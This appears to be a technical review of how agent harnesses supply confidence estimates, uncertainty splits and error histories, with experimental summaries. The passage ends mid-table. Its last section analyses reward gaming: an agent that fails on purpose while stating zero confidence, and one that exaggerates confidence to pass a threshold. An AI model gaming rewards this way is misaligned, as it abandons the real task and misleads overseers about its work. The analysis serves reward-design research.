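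A controller's own deliberation counts against the same budget. On a budget of 400 calls, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with the controller and 62.7% without it. At 1,200 calls, it scored 67.2% with the controller and 65.3% without it.

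## Does a supplied confidence figure improve decisions?

A harness can count tokens exactly, but it can only estimate how likely an agent is to be right. The model also computes some measure of its own uncertainty, so a supplied confidence figure helps only if it is more accurate than that measure or if the agent uses it better.

### What models do without a supplied figure

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether four models act on their own confidence when they can decline to answer. Each model first had to answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to each choice and corrected these probabilities using a separate set of questions. They then asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

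GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted whether it would abstain, with an effect about ten times that of the question's difficulty or subject matter. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

GPT-4o did not choose which questions to skip very well, though. It was right on 63.7% of the questions when it had to answer them all, and on 69.1% of those it chose to answer. Assuming its overall accuracy would still have been 63.7% if it had answered every question, it would have been right on about 60% of those it skipped. A false warning in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer may have made it too cautious.

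Kumaran and colleagues steered the activations of Gemma 3 27B to test whether confidence causes abstention. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering. Steering it towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

This shows that the steering direction controls abstention, but the direction may not represent only confidence. It is built from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so it may partly represent a preference for answering. The paper attributes 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but its measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstain option, which is very close to the outcome the shift is supposed to explain.

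In a final test, the prompt told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. Higher thresholds led to more abstentions, but the models followed the rule loosely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident and the threshold was 46%, it should always have answered, yet it abstained half the time. The instruction had little effect on Gemma until the researchers reworded it. A developer who needs an exact threshold should have software apply it.

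The models also rated their confidence in words, from "no chance" to "almost certain". These ratings were worse than the answer probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they still helped predict abstention in all four models. In Gemma, a probe on the activations just before the answer partly predicted both the ratings and the probabilities, and neither added much to the information in the activations. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that observable confidence measures are "noisy, partial readouts" of a richer internal state.

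Measuring the model's internal doubt more accurately might not tell the agent much more. Gemma's activations distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, about as well as its answer probabilities did. The model's internal doubt affects its behaviour, but a developer who wants to know how often the model is right also needs a record of its results.

These experiments used models that gave a one-number answer without reasoning first. Models that reason at length may judge and use their confidence differently.

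### Obtaining a figure for an agent

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. This works with any model, and the figure can come in the same response as the next action. Token probabilities also take little computation to obtain, but many commercial services do not provide them. They measure how likely a particular wording is, so a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" without any uncertainty about the answer.

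Sampling avoids that problem by running the model several times and counting how many answers have the same meaning. If 16 out of 20 agree, the agreement is 0.8. This measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake will also score highly. Sampling takes a lot of compute for an agent, because a run may have dozens of steps, and it can be hard to decide whether two actions are equivalent. A probe takes little compute to run once trained, but the developer needs access to the model's activations.

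In their survey of uncertainty in agents, Lin and colleagues tested confidence estimates on four models in runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The step number can be informative because easy tasks tend to finish early, so a run still going at step 40 is more likely to fail.

Lin and colleagues also found that measuring calibration across all steps at once can hide overconfidence late in a run. Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.6 at step 5 in 100 runs, and 80 of them succeed. In another 100 runs, it states 0.6 at step 40, and only 40 succeed. Overall, 120 of the 200 runs succeed, so 0.6 looks perfectly calibrated, although it is 0.2 too low at step 5 and 0.2 too high at step 40. The researchers therefore measure calibration separately at each checkpoint, using only the runs that reach it.

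Run length can also make a useless confidence score look informative. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, multiplied together the confidence figures GPT-5.1 stated at each step to predict which runs would succeed. For simulated household tasks, a successful run scored higher than a failed one 91% of the time. Replacing the stated figures with random numbers gave 92%, and a score based only on the number of steps gave 96%. Failed runs were longer, so their scores were the product of more numbers and came out lower whatever the numbers were.

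### Correcting the figure before the agent sees it

Ding and colleagues designed Calibrate-Then-Act to separate estimating confidence from deciding what to do with it. They tested it on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known facts, using the small open model Qwen3-8B. The agent could answer immediately or retrieve a document first. Retrieving multiplied its reward for a correct answer by a factor g, which varied between questions from 0.1 to 0.65.

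The model was badly overconfident. Without retrieval, it answered 22.6% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.618. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 84%.

Isotonic regression cut this error to 0.029. It replaces each stated confidence with how often the model was right on held-out questions at that level, adjusted only so that the corrected figure never falls as the stated one rises. Two questions with the same stated confidence still get the same corrected figure, so the correction makes the figures more realistic without adding information about individual questions.

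If p is the corrected chance of answering correctly without retrieval and r is the chance with it, the agent should retrieve when

r × g ≥ p.

Suppose a model gives 85% confidence to its answer about who directed an obscure film, but only 20% of its answers at that confidence level were correct on held-out questions. Retrieval would raise its chance of being correct to 58%, and g, the multiplier applied to retrieved answers, is 0.5. Retrieving is worth 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29 and answering directly is worth 0.20, so it should retrieve. An agent that relied on the uncorrected 85% would answer directly. If g were 0.3, retrieving would be worth only 0.17, and answering directly would be better.

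The agents in the next table all knew g and the average accuracy after retrieval. Only the last agent also received the corrected chance of being right without retrieval.

| Agent | Retrieved | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Fixed rule: always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Decides without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
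| Decides after reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Decides after reasoning, with corrected confidence | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Reasoning accounts for most of the improvement. The confidence figure raised the reward by another 0.010, or 3.5%, which is small enough to be due to chance on 1,000 questions. Its effect on behaviour was clearer. The agent given the figure retrieved more often when the penalty for retrieval was low and less often when it was high, and its choices matched the best rule more often than those of the other agents.

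An agent that knew only the two fixed-rule accuracies should retrieve whenever g is above 0.226 / 0.578 = 0.39, and would earn about 0.26. Both reasoning agents did better, so they must have judged individual questions to some extent even without a supplied confidence figure.

A model also needs to reason to use the figures. When Qwen3-8B was given the boxes' chances in the box-search puzzle, it followed the best strategy in 94% of games if it could reason first, but in only 20% if it could not.

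### Against ordinary reinforcement learning

Ding and colleagues report question-answering results only for untrained agents, so the comparison with reinforcement learning comes from their file-reading task. The agent must answer a question about a data file without knowing which character separates the columns, which kind of quotation mark the file uses, or whether to skip the first line. It can run a test that reveals one of these settings, or guess them all and run its code. Each test or code run reduces the reward.

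The file's name gives clues about its format. A small separate model learned to turn these clues into probabilities, and its best guess for each format setting was right 67% of the time. The researchers had chosen the formats partly at random, so even the best possible predictor could not have done much better.

Whether the agent should test first depends on how much tests and code runs each reduce the reward. Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.8 and each code run multiplies it by 0.8^0.5 = 0.89. Running all three tests before the code earns 0.8³ × 0.89 = 0.46. The agent could instead run the code with its best guesses and test only if that fails. All three guesses are right about 30% of the time, so this earns 0.3 × 0.89 + 0.7 × 0.89 × 0.46 = 0.55, which is better. If a code run instead reduces the reward as much as four tests do, it multiplies the reward by 0.8⁴ = 0.41. Testing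 first is then better, earning 0.21 compared with 0.18 for guessing first.

The table gives averages for 300 files at four relative costs.

| Agent | Tests | Code runs | Correct | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without probabilities | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Untrained, with probabilities | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Trained, without probabilities | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
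| Trained, with probabilities | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Training raised the reward more than the probabilities did, but the probabilities added 3.5% even after training. Both trained agents had the same examples of file names and formats to learn from, so the probabilities gave the second agent no extra data, only what the first had failed to learn from those examples.

The agent trained with probabilities did better when running code carried a low penalty, because the agent trained without them still tested first. Its reward was significantly higher, by 0.022 when a code run carried half the penalty of a test and by 0.012 when the penalties were equal. The two agents did equally well when running code carried a high penalty, because testing first was then a good policy.

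A program that switched between two fixed strategies according to cost would probably have performed about as well as the trained agent in this simple task. Ding and colleagues also tested the first strategy, which used the probabilities to guess the format and ran code first. The trained agent beat it significantly only when a code run cost four times as much as a test. At that cost, the second strategy, always testing first, did just as well as the trained agent.

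### When the supplied estimate is wrong

Ding and colleagues then made the probabilities progressively worse:

| Probabilities supplied | Accuracy of best guess | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from file names | 67% | 0.269 |
| The same, with 40% of predictions scrambled | 52% | 0.251 |
| Every option equally likely | 46% | 0.251 |
| Right and wrong options swapped, at 95% confidence | 33% | 0.203 |

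The researchers describe this as a smooth decline. Their results do not support their claim that noisy estimates still help, because the agent trained without any probabilities earned a reward of 0.259, slightly more than the agent with scrambled ones. The false 95% figures were much more harmful. They reduced the reward below even that of the untrained agent without probabilities, and the average number of code runs rose from 1.46 to 2.26.

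A supplied estimate can be worse than none, especially if it is confident. Developers need to keep checking it after they deploy an agent, because a correction learned from last year's questions may be wrong for a new model, a new kind of task, or a model whose stated confidence has shifted because training rewarded it.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

A single confidence figure doesn't show what the agent is unsure about. If an agent fixing an invoice bug reports a confidence of 0.4, the bug may be hard to find, or the customer may not have said which date format the invoices should use. More testing could help the agent find the bug, but only the customer can decide the format.

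Matsnev asked agents to report their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request at every step. The uncertainty scale ran from 0 for a fully specified goal to 1 for one with critical details missing. In the prompt, Matsnev instructed agents to ask the user for clarification whenever their uncertainty was 0.5 or more.

The test used five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, with details removed from half the requests, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". F1 measures how well the agents chose when to ask for missing details. It is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of requests the agent asked about that were incomplete, and R is the share of incomplete requests that it asked about. The table averages the results over the five models. The last row is a calculated comparison.

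| Method | F1, shopping | F1, household | Tasks completed, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence figure | 0.18 | 0.39 | 28.6% |
| One figure, kept in the agent's history | 0.21 | 0.50 | 27.8% |
| Separate figures | 0.46 | 0.68 | 27.0% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 0.67 | not tested |

Separate figures produced the highest F1 for every model on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks. But an agent that always asked would have an F1 of 0.67, because half its questions would be needed and it would miss no incomplete request. Separate figures did no better than that on average, and did worse on the shopping tasks. A fairer measure is how often the agent chose correctly whether to ask. With separate figures, it did so 49% of the time on shopping tasks, which is no better than chance, and 68% of the time on household tasks. With one figure, the rates were 32% and 58%.

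The prompt may also explain part of the improvement. Agents with separate figures had a firm rule about when to ask and detailed instructions to look for anything the user had left open. The other agents were simply told to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous. Matsnev did not test the detailed instructions with a single figure, so the experiment cannot show how much separating the figures contributed.

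Producing the figures may also take effort away from the task. In some failed runs, the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and gave little thought to its action. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution". The average fall of 1.6 percentage points in completed tasks could be due to chance, but on one set of simulated websites GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2%. If the harness supplied the figure, the agent would at least not have to produce it.

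Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, calculate doubt about the user's goal and doubt about the world from the agent's likely actions, instead of asking the agent to report them. Their system proposes several interpretations of the goal and estimates the probability of each next action under each one. If the interpretations lead to different actions, the system asks the user. If the action remains uncertain within each interpretation, it uses tools to look for evidence.

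Suppose the invoice agent has two equally likely interpretations of a request and two possible edits. If it would certainly make a different edit under each interpretation, all its doubt is about the request. If it is split evenly between the edits under both interpretations, asking what the customer meant would not help, and it should examine the code. A single confidence figure would be 0.5 in both cases.

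Li and colleagues examined 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks and classified 89.1% of the missing information as facts about the world and 10.9% as facts about the user's wishes. An agent that responded to all doubt by questioning the customer would usually ask the wrong source. On retail and airline tasks, their system succeeded 28.17% of the time, 4.57 percentage points above the best earlier method, and took about two fewer steps. The success rate is better evidence of improved decisions than F1 because it measures completed tasks. The system also included a model trained to write useful questions and a separate tool-based checker, so the gain can't be attributed only to separating the two kinds of doubt.

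### Doubt that disappears at a handoff

Many systems divide a job between several components, and each passes on its result without indicating how uncertain it is. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a weak guess can then look like an established fact, a problem they call confidence laundering.

Suppose one agent diagnoses the invoice bug and another repairs it. The first considers three possible causes and passes on only the most likely, a fault in the code that reads the month. Its message would be the same whether it gave the three causes probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The second agent can check whether the diagnosis is plausible, but it can't tell from the message how confident the first agent was. It may use its whole budget repairing the wrong code when a quick test would have been wiser.

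This part of the argument follows from the set-up, so it needs no experiment. It does not show how often such losses cause failures in practice, or that passing on the doubt would prevent them. The experiment in Shi and colleagues' position paper tests a narrower point.

A small model, Qwen-1.5B, made 20 attempts to answer each question using web search. A question was labelled uncertain if the answers varied widely in meaning. A second component then had to predict that label from what the model passed on.

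| Passed on with the answer | Chance of ranking an uncertain question above a certain one | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 70.3% |
| An uncertainty score | 67% | 76.7% |
| A description of the doubt in words | 79% | 79.2% |
| Data from the model's activations | 87% | 89.3% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that components should pass on some of their internal activations. Their experiment supports the claim that a score loses information about how much a model's answers vary. But the second component only predicted labels and did not decide whether to check an answer or search again, so the experiment cannot show that the system would complete more tasks. The labels also measured whether the model was consistent, not whether it was right. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, activations contained more information about a model's confidence than its stated figure did, but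 were poor at identifying correct answers.

The accuracy figures may also be less impressive than they look. About 79% of the questions were uncertain by one of the paper's definitions. If the test used that definition, a component that labelled every question uncertain would have been about as accurate as the one that received a description in words.

Activations are also hard to use in practice because both components need compatible models whose internals the developer can access, and people cannot read the activations passed between them. A short description of the doubt works with any model, and an overseer can read it.

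Matsnev reports a limited test of carrying doubt, expressed in words, from one step of an agent's run to the next. One version of the agent kept its earlier confidence figures and explanations in its history, and another discarded them. Keeping them raised the average F1 from 0.18 to 0.21 on shopping tasks and from 0.39 to 0.50 on household tasks, but did not increase the number of tasks completed.

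## Does a record of past errors help or harm?

An agent may see its own mistakes in four forms. Suppose the invoice agent has edited the line that reads the month, and the dates are still wrong. The harness could leave the bad edit in the history without comment, add a specific message such as "expected 3 April, got 4 March", report only that the edit was wrong, or show a running count such as "failed attempts: 3".

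*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) compares kinds of feedback on a faulty program in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If the fault could be in any of 32 lines, finding it takes five bits. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit and usually far less. If one of 1,000 possible edits is right and the agent tries one at random, the verdict provides about 0.011 bits on average, because it will almost certainly be "fail" and rule out only that edit. The program's actual output carries at least as much information about the fault as the verdict, and a trace of its variables at every step carries at least as much as the output.

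*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) argues that knowing where an attempt went wrong can help much more than knowing only that it failed. With ten yes-or-no choices, there are 1,024 possible attempts. Learning that one attempt failed leaves 1,023, while learning that its first choice was wrong leaves 512.

An agent might infer from a running count of its errors that its recent work has been unreliable, or that it should try another approach, but the count does not show where the fault is either.

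### Mistakes left in the history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied mistakes left without comment, using a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words. At each turn it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

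The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15.

Mistakes would accumulate even at a constant error rate. A model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 14 at 95%. But the models also became less accurate at individual turns over the run. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so inheriting wrong totals can't alone explain the decline.

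The decline could have come from the growing length of the history or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. A loss of accuracy with a fully correct history would be due to length, and any further loss as the share of wrong answers rose would be due to the mistakes. They found both kinds of loss. Accuracy fell consistently as they added more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

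Larger models stayed more accurate over many turns but were no better at handling past errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but became less accurate as the error rate in that history rose. The researchers suggest that models continue the pattern of their past answers, and that larger models are better at continuing patterns, including patterns of errors.

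The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models trained to reason did so before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation, and the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the history. The models' reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

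Prompting models to check their previous total at each turn, and recalculate it if necessary, gave mixed results. This helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text filled its context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Shortening the history worked better. Gemma 3 12B stayed accurate for longer when given only its most recent turns, and the shorter the history, the better it did. This suits a running total because the model needs only the latest total and the next word, but the invoice agent might need a record of an edit it made forty steps ago.

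The researchers also examined failed runs on three more realistic tests of agents. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because the researchers included agents that repeated actions or misjudged their progress, and did not vary the mistakes in the history to see whether those mistakes caused the failures.

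### Is reasoning enough?

Reasoning models can still be misled by a failed attempt at the problem they are working on. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two incorrect solutions and told them to check each one before writing their own. Accuracy on competition mathematics typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On ten hard problems from a 2024 competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 52% to 18% after it saw one wrong solution.

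Stronger models' scores fell much less. GPT-5 scored about 88% on the same ten problems with or without the wrong solution, and fell from 88% to 82% on 13 problems from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99% on the first set and fell from 94% to 90% on the second. With so few problems, the small drops are uncertain.

Even when told only that the solution was wrong and not to copy it, the open models generally did worse than with no solution at all. Their new answers to an arithmetic puzzle were also closer in structure to the wrong solution than answers written from scratch were.

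The two results may differ because Sinha and colleagues' reasoning models could ignore earlier totals, while Cheng and colleagues told their models to examine the wrong solution. An agent repairing its own code usually has to examine the faulty version too.

Training a model to notice mistakes may not be enough either. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, trained models to recognise and correct artificial errors in their reasoning, but the models often repeated an error even after catching it. The researchers attribute this partly to differences between the artificial errors and the models' own. These differences may explain why reinforcement learning, where a model practises on its own mistakes, works better.

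Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated the effect of a failed action from that of its error message in six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). After the harness recorded a failed tool call and its error, the probability that a model would choose that call from four candidates rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, 83% of the effect remained, so the effect came mainly from having the text of the call in the history.

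The remedy is to keep the diagnosis and remove the exact call. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong eliminated 76% of the effect. Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help. Deleting the whole attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Much larger models may behave differently.

### Specific messages and bare verdicts

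Researchers have disagreed about how well models use feedback on their mistakes. In Reflexion, a 2023 method from Shinn and colleagues, agents wrote a critique of a failed attempt before trying again, and did better than agents that skipped this step. Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues argued that models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information.

A second attempt might succeed without any feedback, so comparing retries with a single attempt cannot show whether a record of past errors helps. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, therefore compared four kinds of retry on 378 short programming tasks. After each failure, a small Qwen2.5-Coder model either started over or saw its failed program with one of three kinds of feedback. The table gives the share of tasks solved within eight retries.

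| Model size (parameters) | Fresh start | Program and "incorrect" | Program and test output | Program, test output and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The two smaller models did best when they did not see their failed program. Adding test output to the bare verdict did not significantly improve results at any model size. Models that saw their failed program often returned almost the same one (in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% after a fresh start). The disadvantage of seeing the failed program was smaller for better models, probably because their failed programs are better starting points.

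Adnan and Kuhn found that more detailed feedback helped larger models. They gave Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters another six attempts at 1,014 tasks that the models had failed to solve in six attempts, even with ordinary error messages. The models either started fresh each time or received feedback that showed the value of each variable beside the line that produced it. They solved 227 tasks with fresh attempts and 299 with the detailed feedback. For the largest model, the figures were 34 and 58 out of 214.

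Detailed feedback did no better than fresh attempts on 449 harder algorithmic problems. The model solved 22 with detailed feedback and 29 with fresh attempts, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these problems had hidden tests that returned only a verdict. Even where the model could see the failing input, the values in the feedback did not help, probably because they show what a program did and cannot supply a better algorithm.

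Specific messages also worked better in other experiments. In *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model tried to repair 81 failed translations of C code into Rust. It repaired 36 when it received the compiler's message, but 22 when the software only steered it away from the failed text. In ten of twelve settings in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), adding a written diagnosis to a verdict on faulty code led to better repairs than adding code for generating a failing input.

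### When the mistake still needs repair

A harness could prevent self-conditioning by removing mistakes from the history. That is harmless in a running-total task that does not penalise old errors, but an agent's mistakes often have lasting effects. A bad edit, for example, stays in the file after the harness deletes the record of it.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They saved 319 partly finished tasks in which an agent had entered a wrong value into a plan, such as the wrong meal in a weekly menu. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from the same point with different versions of the history. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or incorrect entries that the model got right.

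| History shown to the model | Entries correct |
|---|---|
| Original history | 50.1% |
| Original, with a note containing no useful information | 50.6% |
| Original, with a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value | 65.8% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The rewritten history contained the correct value but implied that the entry needed no more work. The models did worse with this history than when the mistake was left visible. More of the drop in performance came from other entries than from the rewritten one, and the researchers cannot fully explain why.

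A second set of runs from the same saved tasks tested whether the agent benefits from being told which entry is wrong or from being given the correct value. A note that identified the wrong entry without giving a replacement raised the score by 1.6 points over a neutral note, with a 97.5% confidence interval from −1.0 to +4.4. A note with only the correct value raised it by 11.7 points over the original history. Most of the benefit therefore came from the correct value, which a harness often does not have.

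False error messages also did harm. Another test varied whether a database update had taken effect and whether the history showed success or failure. When the update had not taken effect, the models completed 45% of tasks after a true failure message and 28% after a false success message. When it had, they completed 49% after a true success message and 38% after a false failure message. After false failure messages, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the update, creating a duplicate record in 51% of the runs where that was possible.

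Agents also need some way to discover mistakes that produce no error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated a tool's result as a problem in 91% of trials with an explicit error message, but in only about 59% of trials where the tool silently returned a wrong result. *FeatureArc* (2026) followed coding agents through successive additions to the same software. After a failed stage, the agents never noticed the earlier error in 95% of cases. They repaired it in 34 of the 50 cases where they did notice. An explicit signal could therefore help even if leaving raw mistakes in the history does harm, but the errors they noticed may also have been easier to fix.

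### Can a model keep its own count?

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed up the work on self-conditioning with a 400-step record-keeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B copied a code, added two numbers, checked whether the code had appeared before and wrote how many records it had processed. It answered without reasoning first, and its answers stayed in the history.

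The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. According to Serval, this does not contradict the incorrect totals that Sinha and colleagues found. Their task required looking up and adding numbers of up to two digits at every turn, while this counter only increased by one. The model may simply have continued an obvious sequence.

When Serval inserted irrelevant text before each record, the model made counting errors in all 20 runs. Giving the model an accurate list of the codes it had already seen had the same effect, although the list helped it recognise repeated codes. When Serval added 10 to one of the model's past counts, the model continued from the false number in all 20 runs. If each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it in every run, usually at the next step.

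Another experiment kept the irrelevant text and added different reminders over 200 steps:

| Added to the irrelevant text | Runs with a counting error | Lines with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Correct count before every record | 0 of 20 | 0% |
| Uninformative text of the same length | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Correct count once, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |

After a single correction, four of the 15 runs with an error stayed correct to the end, four recovered for at least five steps before going wrong again, and five never recovered. A harness should therefore calculate a count itself and repeat it at every step, at least for a model like this one. But Serval counted records rather than mistakes, and did not test whether knowing the number of past mistakes improves later work.

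### Testing an error count by itself

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of an error count. In the closest studies, Pakhomov and colleagues tested a verdict on one entry instead of an error count, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that a higher number of reported failures strengthened a model's "going badly" direction. The second study did not test whether the number affected the quality of the model's work.

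Observational data can show only that an error count predicts failure. In *Beyond Final Code* (2025), coding agents solved 54.4% of tasks when they encountered no errors, 58.6% with one or two, and 22.6% with more than 20. Harder tasks probably caused both more errors and more failures. A falling error count can also be misleading. On financial-modelling tasks in *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one error in 47% of the tasks where it had made any, but completed only 9% of them correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one in 50% and completed 45%.

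A direct test could use Pakhomov and colleagues' method of restarting agents from saved points. Suppose the invoice agent has made three failed attempts. Each copy would continue from the same files and history, with only the status line changed:

| Version | Status line |
|---|---|
| Count shown | failed attempts: 3 |
| Count hidden | a neutral line of the same length |
| Count falsified downwards | failed attempts: 0 |
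| Count falsified upwards | failed attempts: 9 |

The test should include saved points with zero, three and nine real failures, so that a high count is sometimes true. If the true count improves the work more than either false count, the agent is using the information. If a higher count makes the work worse whether or not it is true, the number itself is harmful. If all three counts help equally, the line may only remind the agent to check its work.

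An agent that can see its whole history could count its failures itself, so researchers should repeat the test with older steps summarised and the number of failures left out of the summary. They should also record how often the agent checks its work, gives up or cheats, because showing it the count could change these behaviours without changing the success rate. Rewards should not depend on the count, because that would give the agent an added incentive to hide errors.

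The effect could be small. Pakhomov and colleagues tested a bare verdict on 319 saved tasks with two models, and still could not distinguish a gain of 1.6 points from no effect. Halving the width of the interval around that estimate would take about four times as many independent tasks.

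## Do models shift a signal once they are scored on it?

Most experiments on confidence figures and error counts tested whether an agent worked better with the signal, and the agent's reward did not depend on the figure. In experiments where the reward did depend on it, training sometimes made the figure more accurate and sometimes made it stop tracking what it used to measure. Training also sometimes made the agent's work worse, because an agent can easily predict its result when it is sure to fail.

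### Paying for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning on questions with known answers usually gives a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This scores a lucky guess the same as a careful answer, and an admission of ignorance the same as a confident mistake. Mehul Damani, a doctoral student, says in MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* that, as a result, "the model naturally learns to guess when it is unsure."

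A developer can instead base the reward on the Brier score. Lower Brier scores are better, so the reward for one answer is

1 − (c − Y)²,

where c is the stated confidence and Y is the outcome (1 or 0).

Suppose the invoice agent has written a repair with a 0.7 chance of working. If it states 0.7, it scores 0.91 when the repair works and 0.51 when it fails, for an average of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. If it overstates its confidence as 1.0, it scores 1 when the repair works and 0 when it fails, for a lower average of 0.70.

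For any true chance p, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Once the agent has chosen its repair, it can change only the last term, which is zero when c equals p. A scoring rule is called proper when, as here, honest confidence is the best report. But an agent that overstates the chance by 0.3 loses 0.09, while one that overstates it by 0.1 loses only 0.01, so the score gives training only a weak signal for correcting small errors.

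### The deliberately wrong answer

Because the agent also chooses the repair, it can raise its score by making sure the repair fails. The term p(1 − p) is zero when success or failure is certain. An agent that submits a change it knows is useless and states a confidence of 0 therefore scores 1 every time, compared with 0.79 for the honest attempt. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it hasn't corrected the dates on the invoices.

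Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, removed the loophole by adding a point for a correct answer. They also left out the constant 1, which is the same for every answer, so their reward is

Y − (c − Y)².

When the agent reports its confidence honestly, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The honest attempt now earns 0.49 and the deliberate failure earns 0. Since p² rises with p, the agent does best by choosing the repair most likely to work and stating its true chance of success.

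With a bonus of less than one point for a correct answer, an agent could still gain by failing on purpose. If the bonus were half a point, an honest attempt would earn p² − 0.5p on average, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. An agent with a 0.3 chance of success would average −0.06 for trying and 0 for failing on purpose. With a bonus of λ, the honest reward changes with p at a rate of λ − 1 + 2p. This rate is nonnegative for every p only if λ is at least 1, so one point is the smallest bonus that fully removes the incentive to fail on purpose.

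Damani and colleagues prove that a large enough bonus for correct answers removes the incentive to fail deliberately, provided the scoring rule's penalties have an upper limit. The logarithmic score, another common proper rule, has no such limit, so for any bonus, some questions are hard enough that deliberate failure earns a higher expected reward than an honest attempt.

The proof assumes that nothing else depends on the stated figure. Suppose the invoice agent's repair has a 0.20 chance of working, and the harness ends the run with no reward if the agent states less than 0.30. An honest report of 0.20 earns 0. Stating 0.30 keeps the run going and earns 0.2² − 0.1² = 0.03 on average, so the agent does better by exaggerating slightly. The developer could remove this incentive by giving a stopped run a reward of 0.09 (0.30²), because an agent whose true chance of success is below 0.30 could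 then gain nothing by exaggerating.

### What the corrected reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model often had good reason to be uncertain. They tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

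| Model | Correct, similar questions | Calibration error | Correct, other sets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
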